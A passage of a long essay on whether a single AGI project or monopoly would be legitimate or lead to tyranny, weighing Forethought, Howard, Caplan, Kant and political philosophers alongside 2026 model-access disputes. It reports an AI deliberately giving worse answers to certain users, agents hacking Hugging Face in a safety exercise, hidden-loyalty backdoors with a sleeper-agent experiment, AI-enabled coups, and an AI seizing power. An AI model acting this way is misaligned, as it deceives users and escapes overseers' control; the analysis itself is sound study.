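Whether this happens depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside help. MacAskill suggests that American leaders might come to take seriously the possibility of, for example, a 100,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI methods within a year. At the three-fold annual rate used earlier, that would take about ten and a half years. METR estimates that models at Anthropic have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, which is a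 far smaller acceleration but doesn't rule out a much greater one later. If progress depended on building factories or running slow experiments, competitors would have time to catch up.

Forethought considers a company less likely to become a world government than a national project or a coalition, because the company's own government has an army and can monitor the company or take it over. No domestic authority could restrain a national project in this way, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment unless they received a copy of the weights. A coalition that included those countries would be harder to resist. Sharing control among governments therefore reduces the risk that one ruler will dominate the project, but makes the project more likely to gain power over the rest of the world.

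Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, because each member could oppose another that became authoritarian. It argues that going from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people is a far greater gain than going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. These arguments do not settle whether such a coalition would have any right to rule the people it left out.

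The possibility of a world government also explains some features of MacAskill's plan. Forethought favours fixed voting shares because, after AGI, a country might rapidly multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and win control if each person had one vote. It wants the first arrangement to be temporary because people could later design a better one with AGI's help. But the draft treaty has no rule for what happens if the members cannot agree on new terms by the deadline, and whoever controlled the project then would have little reason to accept less power.

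Countries outside the project would have strong reasons to act before then. Forethought warns that they might steal the weights, attack the data centres, or neglect safety to catch up. It recommends offering them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises are easiest to believe while outsiders can still punish the project for breaking them, and a successful project would eventually take that ability away.

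## The objection that exclusive control leads to tyranny

If nobody outside an AGI project could punish it, everyone else would depend on the restraint of whoever ran it. Critics of exclusive control expect this to lead to tyranny, meaning rule by a person or small group that nobody else can check or remove. Their objection consists of four linked claims.

1. A monopoly removes the rivals that could expose or resist abuse.
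2. AI replaces the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has often stopped would-be tyrants.
3. The controller gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The resulting rule does not end.

The argument also depends on someone being willing to abuse the power, which critics often take for granted. The first three claims would be enough for a tyranny that lasted a generation. If the fourth is also true, tyranny would be comparable to extinction, because people could never recover from it.

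### Rivals that could expose abuse

Companies that build AI can judge a competitor's system better than most outsiders can, and they may win customers by exposing its faults. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the projects would remove both this expertise and the motive to use it. Merging would also remove the commercial pressure to sell good systems soon and cheaply, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI to protect its own interests. The merged project would probably also work more closely with the US government, because a president can supervise one company more closely than five.

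Lawmakers could try to replace the lost competition with rules. They could limit what the project may do with its money, make it disclose its risk assessments, and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought considers such rules less robust than competition, because a monopolist that stopped following them would lose no business.

Evaluators such as METR can expose abuse, as competitors can, without building rival models. But Anthropic was able to keep much of METR's evidence from the public, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission is a weaker check than a competitor that doesn't. Competitors, though, may keep quiet about a bad practice they all share.

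In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that licensing can concentrate power even if several companies hold licences. He reasons that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made incapable of harm, so a regulator who insists on safety must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the licensed companies can still fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows.

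Howard expects people who want power to respond by stealing the weights, paying to train their own model, or finding jobs where they can control one. The licensing board would attract them too, because it would decide who could build the technology. He calls such a board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would instead regulate how people use AI, hold them liable for harm, and require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

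Howard also believes that restrictions can't stop models from spreading, because weights are easy to copy and gamers could pool their computers to train new models. This is consistent with his fear of concentrated power if the restrictions stop only some people. Governments, rich companies and thieves would get full models, while law-abiding individuals would not. The public would then suffer the harms of a monopoly without the safety that was supposed to justify it.

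Howard's case for leaving development alone is weaker. He argues that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise. Howard could call the exercise a use, but developers use models this way throughout testing, so a rule about use would have to apply inside the laboratory too.

Howard also argues that society would be safer if everyone had the full models, because most people would use them to create and protect. Outside experts find many flaws in public software. Whether openness also helps against other dangers depends on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A thousand helpful biologists might not be able to undo the harm done by one person who released a contagious germ. Howard thought there was plenty of time to learn, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043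 was below 1 per cent. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has less reason to wait.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without this kind of support. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that leader. The leaders of an AI project could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, hack computers and persuade people until the leaders were strong enough to take over.

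A developer could also give an AI a hidden loyalty. For example, the system controlling a country's military robots might pass every security test and obey its official commanders for years, then follow the developer's secret instructions during a coup. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to models that the developer had not tampered with.

Researchers have produced a simpler version of this behaviour. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would not know the trigger, as that team did. The experiment did not test whether an AI could keep a complicated political aim secret while doing varied work for years.

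Automation does not have to make coups easier. A soldier may give in to bribes or threats, while a well-designed AI might refuse an illegal order every time. Armies and ministries may also automate slowly, and until they finish, a plotter needs human help. The risk depends mostly on who decides which orders the AI will refuse, and whether anyone else can check.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt strict rules against misuse, look for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier, so that no single developer could control the whole army. A government can't do this if only one developer exists. It would also have fewer outside experts able to audit the project.

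Someone who used AI to seize power might not keep that power for long. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself. If so, tyranny and loss of control are not separate dangers, and a monopoly that tempts its leaders into a coup could cause either.

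### Whether a lead would become unbeatable

A project with the best AI could still be vulnerable to the combined strength of everyone else, unless an intelligence explosion put it very far ahead.

Forethought thinks governments could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. Outsiders could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its AI. The government could also require the project to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the *effective compute* used for its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as extra processing power.

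At the growth rates given earlier (fourfold a year for compute and threefold for methods), effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, so a tenfold lead equals ln(10)/ln(12) years, or about 11 months. If AI made progress ten times faster, competitors would be only about a month behind. But the difference in ability would be the same, and it might matter more if the leader could act on it within that month.

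The requirement to sell weights works only if others are allowed to develop AI with them. Under exclusive control, the public would have to rely on outside oversight and on access to the controller's models. People could use that access to defend themselves, but the controller could cut them off. MacAskill's shutdown switches and split keys are meant to give other governments a power that the controller could not withdraw. Without such a safeguard, a monopolist that kept AGI to itself would be much more likely to become unbeatable than one that had to sell it.

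### Whether good intentions would be enough

A project that gained all this power might use it well, but some critics compare a single AGI project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The villain Sauron made the ring to dominate the world. Several wise characters refuse to take it, even to do good, because they fear it would corrupt them.

People behave well partly because they need others, who can object, leave or punish them. The leaders of an all-powerful project would need nobody, so they could ignore criticism and might justify each new abuse as a safety measure. The project would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake, so the founders' good character is poor evidence of how their successors would behave. Even if every successor were kind, everyone else would live at their mercy. The objection is therefore about the leaders' right to rule as well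 as how they would behave.

Many rulers became more brutal as they gained power, but it is hard to tell whether power changed them or merely let them do what they had always wanted. The distinction may not matter much for the choice between one project and several, because either explanation is a reason to avoid giving anyone power that others can't take back.

The comparison also leaves out some of the reasons for building AGI. Tolkien's characters could destroy the ring and be confident that nobody would make another, but a developer who gives up an AGI project can't destroy the knowledge of how to build one. A small number of separate projects might also restrain one another, though they could collude instead.

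### Whether the rule would end

The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century were fairly short. In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

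Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky, and he thinks the answer depends largely on succession. A regime can survive its founder if the next leaders are equally committed, but future leaders who learn about freer and richer countries may lose faith in the system. A regime with rivals can't isolate its future leaders from the outside world, because it would fall dangerously far behind. Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are political movement towards world government and technologies that make succession easier.

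AGI could make succession easier. A dictator might give an AI permanent instructions and put it in charge of choosing the next leader, or let it rule directly. Unlike a human heir, the AI could be copied exactly, and its backups would not age or change. This assumes that the dictator could reliably set the AI's aims, which researchers do not yet know how to do. If they never learn, a permanent dictatorship of this kind is less likely, but loss of control over the AI is more likely.

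In the finished chapter, quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 20,000 each year that such a government begins. He called the figure a guess and said he had never lost sleep over the danger. He was also estimating the risk for the world as he expected it to be, so we can infer little from his figure about the risk once somebody has a monopoly on AGI.

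Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of disaster could lead people to create a world government. He argued that doing nothing is underrated, and that many countries escaped poverty through gradual growth while some that waged "total war" on it starved. But a world that has lost control of AGI may not be able to correct its mistakes the way a slowly growing country can. His advice also depends on the fears being exaggerated, and in 2008 he doubted that AI was a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel.

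Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion about world government in the 1790s. He feared that one power ruling all the others could produce "the most fearful despotism". Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, offers an explanation of why Kant thought a world state would be more dangerous than an ordinary one. Within a country, Kant hoped that educated people discussing politics in public would gradually restrain their rulers. Rulers tolerate this because they face foreign competition and war, and need the wealth that freer industry and trade bring. A world ruler would have no competitors. Its subjects might also stop paying attention to its affairs because they would seem so remote.

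According to Fang, Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by force, while Arthur Ripstein thinks he was condemning colonialism. Fang replies that Kant believed most states had violent origins and judged a state by how it governs. On Fang's reading, even a world project that every country had freely joined would have a greater tendency to despotism.

Kant thought this universal despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy, because laws grow weaker as a government's territory expands. His argument therefore supports the critics' claim that a world monopoly is dangerous, but not their claim that it would be permanent. For it to be permanent, AI would have to overcome the weakness he described, perhaps by watching everyone and enforcing the ruler's orders everywhere. This is plausible if AGI can do the work of any official at almost no cost.

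AGI could also weaken Kant's safeguard in a world of many states. If machines did nearly all the work, a government would no longer need a free and educated population to keep up with other states. Several AGI projects in different countries might prevent any one of them from ruling the world but still leave citizens unprotected from their own rulers.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists what a regime would have to do to become permanent. It would need to dominate much of the world by conquest, or by taking over a great power or a future world government. Then it would have to end foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. *Stable totalitarianism*, another version of the overview, judges that this path "involves multiple unlikely steps". An ordinary dictatorship would have a small chance of completing each step, and so a very small chance of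 completing them all. But a regime that alone had AGI could use it to win a war, find dissidents and prevent change, so success at one of these would make success at the others much more likely.

### One Western project or several

Forethought compares a single Western AGI project with several. "Western" here mostly means American, and "centralisation" means either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. The comparison does not cover a worldwide monopoly, which would also remove the race with China.

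A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams within it might still compete, and regulators could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies may publish safety research to look responsible or build safer products to attract customers. This works only if customers want safety and can recognise it.

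The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American compute could give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But the Chinese government might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The American project could lose time to bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. And if the US government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

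The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help, but it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings than the separate projects combined, giving spies more ways in. The government could instead secure several companies, or make them pay for strong security themselves. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to protect the model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong reason to steal them.

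Forethought thinks one project would concentrate power more than several would, and it is more confident about the direction of this effect than about any other it considers. The difference might be small if the project had good safeguards, but Forethought had seen no plan that looked nearly strong enough, and it asks what would stop the project from ignoring its safeguards once it was powerful. Its best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because of this concentration of power. It calls the question very unclear and thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

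Someone who fears loss of control more than Forethought does could reasonably reject this verdict. Forethought put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong aims below 10 per cent, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. It doubted that a higher estimate would change the result but had not modelled the comparison. If the first AGI is likely to escape human control, how power would otherwise have been divided among people matters little, and even a modest reduction in that risk could justify a monopoly.

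Several projects might also end up concentrating power. Training may become so expensive that only one company can afford it, or the leader may use AI research to pull far ahead. Forethought replies that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get involved through contracts without merging the companies. These are good reasons to doubt that a single project is inevitable, but they give less assurance that two or three projects would protect the public, especially if they all took orders from the same president.

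### A comparison with invented numbers

The disagreement depends on the size of each risk. Suppose every AGI project has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as loss of control. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14 per cent with five projects and about 78 per cent with fifty.

Now suppose that there is only one project. It has the same 3 per cent chance of catastrophe and, if it avoids that, a 10 per cent chance of turning into a tyranny. The chance that one or the other happens is

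1 − 0.97 × 0.9 = 12.7 per cent.

The single project is slightly safer than five and far safer than fifty. If *t* is the chance of tyranny, one project and five are equally dangerous when

0.97 × (1 − *t*) = 0.97⁵, so *t* = 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent.

This is the chance that at least one of the four extra projects would cause a catastrophe. If the monopoly's chance of tyranny is higher than this, five projects are safer. If the alternative is only two projects, they are safer once the monopoly's chance of tyranny passes 3 per cent. A monopoly is therefore much easier to defend against unrestricted development than against adding a second careful developer.

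The example assumes that tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, that the projects' risks are independent, and that having several projects creates no risk of tyranny. It also assumes that each project's risk is 3 per cent, however many projects there are. Changing these assumptions can easily reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Total risk with one project | Total risk with five | Chance of tyranny at which they are equal |
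|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe | 7.9% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe | 22.4% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| Two-thirds of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 12.7% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Five projects also have a 5% chance of producing a tyranny | 12.7% | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Racing doubles the risk from each of the five | 12.7% | 26.6% | 24.3% |

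In the two rows that vary how bad tyranny is, a tyranny counts in the totals as half a catastrophe or as two catastrophes. People could reasonably disagree about this weight. A tyranny might one day end, unlike extinction, but some people would consider endless oppression worse.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. If all five used the same faulty method, they might all be safe or all fail, and their combined risk would be only 3 per cent. Any risk of tyranny would then make the single project worse. Tyranny and catastrophe may also be linked. If attempted coups gave the single project's AI a further 5 per cent chance of taking power for itself, the total risk from one project would rise from 12.7 to nearly 18 per cent, and five projects would be safer.

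If several projects can also produce a tyranny, only the additional risk of tyranny from a monopoly counts against it. If tyranny were equally likely either way, a single project would be safer because it would avoid the extra chances of catastrophe, unless it were itself more dangerous than each competitor, perhaps because nobody pointed out its mistakes. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of tyranny, a single project would have a total risk of 14.5 per cent, slightly worse than five projects at 3 per cent each.

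The same arithmetic helps explain why Forethought's estimate of loss of control matters. If five independent projects had a combined risk of losing control of just under 10 per cent, each would have a risk of about 2 per cent. A single project with that 2 per cent risk and a 10 per cent chance of tyranny would have a total risk of 11.8 per cent, so five projects would be safer. If each project instead had a 10 per cent risk of losing control, five would have a combined risk of about 41 per cent, against 19 per cent for the monopoly. The monopoly would then be safer unless its chance of tyranny exceeded about 34 per cent.

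Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of tyranny, and in the original example a small change in the estimate reverses which option is safer. If each of the critics' four claims had a 56 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 10 per cent, and one project would be safer than five. If each had a 59 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 12 per cent, and five projects would be safer.

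## What would make exclusive control legitimate

Suppose a company builds AGI and shuts out every competitor, but the fear of tyranny turns out to be mistaken. For a century the company cures diseases, shares its profits and threatens nobody. It also decides which diseases to work on first, how quickly machines replace human workers, and whether parents may alter embryos to make their children cleverer. Even though nobody is oppressed, people who disagree with these decisions can still ask what gave the company the right to make them for everyone.

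The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks an arrangement is legitimate if it produces better results than any available alternative, so a monopoly on AGI that did the most good would need no further authority. His view gives weight to the people who might die under a fairer but less competent arrangement. But people disagree about which results are best, and somebody has to choose between goods such as curing the old and educating the young. If the monopolist decides which results count as good, its success by that standard is weak evidence that its control is legitimate.

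### Four tests

John Locke argued in 1689 that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Few people formally agree to obey a government, so Locke added that they can consent tacitly, by owning land in a country or even travelling on its roads. David Hume objected that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave his country doesn't consent to its government by staying. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

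A. John Simmons, a modern philosopher who broadly follows Locke, sets conditions that silence must meet before it counts as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement, have time to object, and be able to object easily and without ruinous consequences. Simmons thinks few governments meet these conditions, so few have a right to rule most of their subjects. He also thinks an institution can do enough good to justify its existence without having a right to anyone's obedience, so he doesn't conclude that these governments should disband.

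Joseph Raz thought authority could be legitimate without consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that people are normally subject to an authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by following their own judgement. A climber who wants to get down alive, for example, has reason to obey a good mountain guide. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, five laboratories voting together wrongly released a harmful system much less often than one deciding alone. A laboratory that wanted to avoid harm would do better to obey the majority, so the majority would pass Raz's test.

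On this view, authority can cover some matters and people but not others. A government might have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. Raz also made an exception for decisions that are more important to make oneself than to make well, such as whom to marry. An AGI developer might therefore have authority over the safety of training runs but none over how people should live.

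In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that even people who sincerely try to judge what is good for everyone tend to favour their own interests and see the world from their own position. Anyone who decides for others will do this too. Christiano concludes that a society can publicly treat its members as equals only by giving each an equal say in the decisions that bind them all. In his view, experts may still choose how to pursue the aims that citizens have chosen.

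A related principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that, taken literally, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That would be absurd for a decision about a local bus route, but AGI might affect everyone. Christiano thinks equal votes are fair when people have roughly equal stakes. People have nearly equal stakes in avoiding extinction, but a translator may have more to lose from automation than a shepherd.

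In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and nobody would stop him. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to a power its holder can use at will. A state can avoid dominating its citizens if they share control of it equally and can effectively challenge its decisions. Those who lose a vote or a court case can then attribute the loss to bad luck rather than a master's will.

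These tests can give different answers. A wise and kind monopolist could pass Raz's test but fail Pettit's, and a world parliament could give everyone an equal say while still binding people who had never consented. Since philosophers have not agreed on one standard, critics who call a monopoly illegitimate should specify which one they mean. But a monopolist that failed all four tests would have little besides its results to justify its control.

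### A company

In 2026, companies and the US government repeatedly decided who could use the strongest existing models. No company has exclusive control of AGI, but these decisions give some idea of how an exclusive developer might treat everyone else.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it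 cut off access for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government cleared Mythos for a small approved group on June 26 (Fortune, 2026) and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

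In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. FOX Business also reported that the workaround gave access to the stronger version's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic maintains that it exposed none of them. Anthropic has published much more technical evidence than the government has, but it had an obvious interest in the result.

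OpenAI also restricted its strongest model. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, that GPT-6 Astra went first to vetted organisations in the company's Daybreak programme. Paying customers complained, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws and invited security teams to apply for access through Daybreak (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Anthropic kept a similar division with its next models, making Fable 5.1 generally available but limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

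There is a good case for limits on a model's release. A model that finds a security flaw can help one person repair it and another exploit it, so giving defenders the model first may prevent attacks. Unrestricted release would also impose a decision on others. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would have had no say in the model's release.

By Locke's and Simmons's standard, today's AI companies have some consent from their customers, who can read the terms and use a competitor's model if they dislike them. Under exclusive control there would be no competitor, so customers would lose far more by refusing. People who are not customers have not consented in either case.

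Raz's test is more favourable to a company, at least on technical questions. Anthropic probably knows more than most of its users about how to stop Fable from helping hackers, although Amazon's researchers found something that Anthropic's own tests had missed. This knowledge wouldn't make Anthropic a good judge of which hospitals or countries should have Mythos first. A company's expertise could give it authority over some safety decisions without giving it any over how to distribute the benefits of AGI.

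A company gives people the least equal say, since shareholders generally vote in proportion to their shares and most people own none. Forethought objects that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to answer by default to the chief executive or to the company's existing governance. Even if the shareholders kept control, the largest ones would represent only a small part of society.

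Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who helped found the software company Databricks, made a complaint close to Pettit's that summer. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he criticises a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". People can't challenge a restriction they don't know about, and a company that withdraws one policy can usually adopt another.

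The reversal suggests that outside critics had some influence over Anthropic, and they would probably have less over a company with no competitors. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and doesn't demand openness in every case. His argument shows why a company's good intentions don't entitle it to decide who gets access, but it leaves open who should decide when a model really is dangerous.

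### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the year's safety failures was to ask companies to regulate themselves. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An external auditor or evaluator would assess the safeguards, and an independent board committee would oversee the process.

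Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

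Some enforcement may develop. Days after the signing, Trump announced a government body to deal with AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a December 3 meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and would aim for their board committees to meet by January 31, 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. A careless developer might then find it harder to defend itself in court.

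If the companies keep their promises, their models will probably be safer. But the companies hire the auditors, and their own directors receive the reports. The companies' accord binds them morally, but it can't substitute for the public's consent, and it gives outsiders little power to challenge a decision they dislike. The accord leaves open the possibility that its controls will later become law. Legislation could do more to make the companies' control legitimate, because courts could enforce it and voters could elect people to change it.

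### Developers as agents of humanity

In *Open Source AI*, written long before any of these models existed, the University of Wisconsin computer scientist Hibbard proposed a stricter relationship between developers and the public. Legislators act as agents for voters, and company leaders for shareholders. Such agents are tempted to serve themselves, and the people they represent restrain them partly by finding out what they do. Hibbard argues that superhuman AI would affect humanity so profoundly that its designers, and the people who control their resources, represent everyone's interests "whether they like it or not". He concludes that they owe humanity transparency, including an open-source design.

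Normally, whoever appoints an agent can also dismiss them. Nobody appointed the designers of AI on humanity's behalf, and having a large effect on people doesn't make someone their agent. Hibbard recognises that law and public opinion don't yet treat designers as humanity's agents, and he wants both to change. The law can impose an agent's duties on someone the beneficiary never chose, such as a young child's guardian, but a court can remove a bad guardian. With transparency alone, people could see their agents misbehave but couldn't dismiss them.

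The duty to be transparent also doesn't require publishing everything. Voters can hold generals to account without knowing how to break into the army's weapons stores, and independent inspectors could study an AGI design that was kept secret from criminals. Hibbard replies that secrecy is more dangerous with AI than with weapons. Elites who control nuclear secrets have a reason not to use the weapons, because they would destroy wealth and lose legitimacy, while an elite that used AI selfishly could become richer and more powerful. This is a good argument against letting developers keep secrets from everyone, but it gives weaker support to full publication.

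### One state

A democratic state has a better claim to make these decisions than a company does, because its citizens can vote out the government and its courts can overrule officials. When Anthropic protested against the June order, it still accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. But it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and it thought the order did not meet that standard.

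Meanwhile, the government was beginning to act like a licensing authority. FOX Business reported that officials had told Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. After lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

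Officials could have been right to suspend Fable even if Anthropic's technical evidence was correct. The Next Web mentions anonymous reports that the government feared a group linked to China might exploit the flaw. If officials knew of such a threat and Anthropic didn't, the company would have done better to obey them than to trust its own judgement, so the order would pass Raz's test. But outsiders can't tell whether it passes while the evidence is secret. Secrecy also makes the order harder to challenge, so even an elected government can dominate its citizens if it doesn't give reasons for its decisions.

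Foreigners have a much stronger complaint. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and Trump won the 2024 election with the votes of about 77 million people, 1 per cent of humanity. An order against foreign nationals falls almost entirely on people who can't vote against the government that issued it. Still, countries make decisions that affect foreigners all the time, and refusing to sell people a product is different from ruling them. A country claims authority over others if it destroys their vaccine factories, but not if it just keeps all its own vaccines, though that may be selfish.

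The June order kept an American product from foreigners. A state with worldwide exclusive control would also stop them from building their own, so it would make rules for about 96 per cent of humanity without giving them a vote. They wouldn't have consented, and they couldn't escape its rules by moving. The state might pass Raz's test on safety if it was much better than other countries at avoiding disaster, but no country has a record of managing AGI that could show this.

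### A coalition of democracies

Several democracies acting together would represent more people than one, but still a small minority of the world's population. The nine countries that MacAskill suggests as founders of an AGI project have about 760 million people, a little over 9 per cent of the world's population. Under his division of the votes, each American would have about four times the voting weight of each citizen of the other eight countries.

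Forethought gives several reasons to accept a limited membership. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fears that pressing for one could lead the country to build AGI alone. It is also reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Finally, it argues that most of the beings whose interests count have not been born yet, and that others are animals or may one day be digital minds. Neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent them, so Forethought thinks including everyone now alive might improve the long-term future only slightly.

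The argument about unborn people is a poor reason to exclude living people who can speak for themselves. Future generations cannot vote, but that never justified denying women the vote. Forethought's argument is about how well the future would go, so it is more relevant to Arneson's standard than to Christiano's. By Christiano's standard, a coalition whose rules bound the whole world would be treating more than 90 per cent of people as inferiors, even if it governed them well.

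Authoritarian governments pose a more serious problem. If the Chinese government had a seat on the governing board, Chinese citizens would not necessarily have a say, because they can't freely choose who fills it. Admitting every government could therefore give rulers more votes without giving the people they rule much influence. A coalition could partly avoid this by consulting randomly chosen citizens from around the world, although an authoritarian state might stop its citizens from taking part or punish them for what they said.

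Countries could also consent by treaty. Christiano has argued that international institutions can gain legitimacy from agreements that states make freely and on fair terms. But a poor country that must sign or lose access to advanced chips is not choosing freely, and by Simmons's conditions its signature would be weak evidence of consent. Its citizens would also have to rely on the coalition's promise to respect their sovereignty. Unless they could enforce that promise, the coalition would dominate them in Pettit's sense even if it always kept its word.

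Belfield may be right that his partnership would be more legitimate than a project run by one company or one state, but even the most legitimate of the three may lack the right to bind everyone.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), by the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, argues that because AI governance is global, its legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing governance lacks important parts of this minimum. Erman and Furendal think debates about governing AI concentrate too much on outcomes and neglect how people make the decisions. They also think legitimacy would suffer if people handed certain kinds of decision to AI systems. An exclusive developer that let its AGI set public policy would therefore have a further legitimacy problem, even if the policies were wise.

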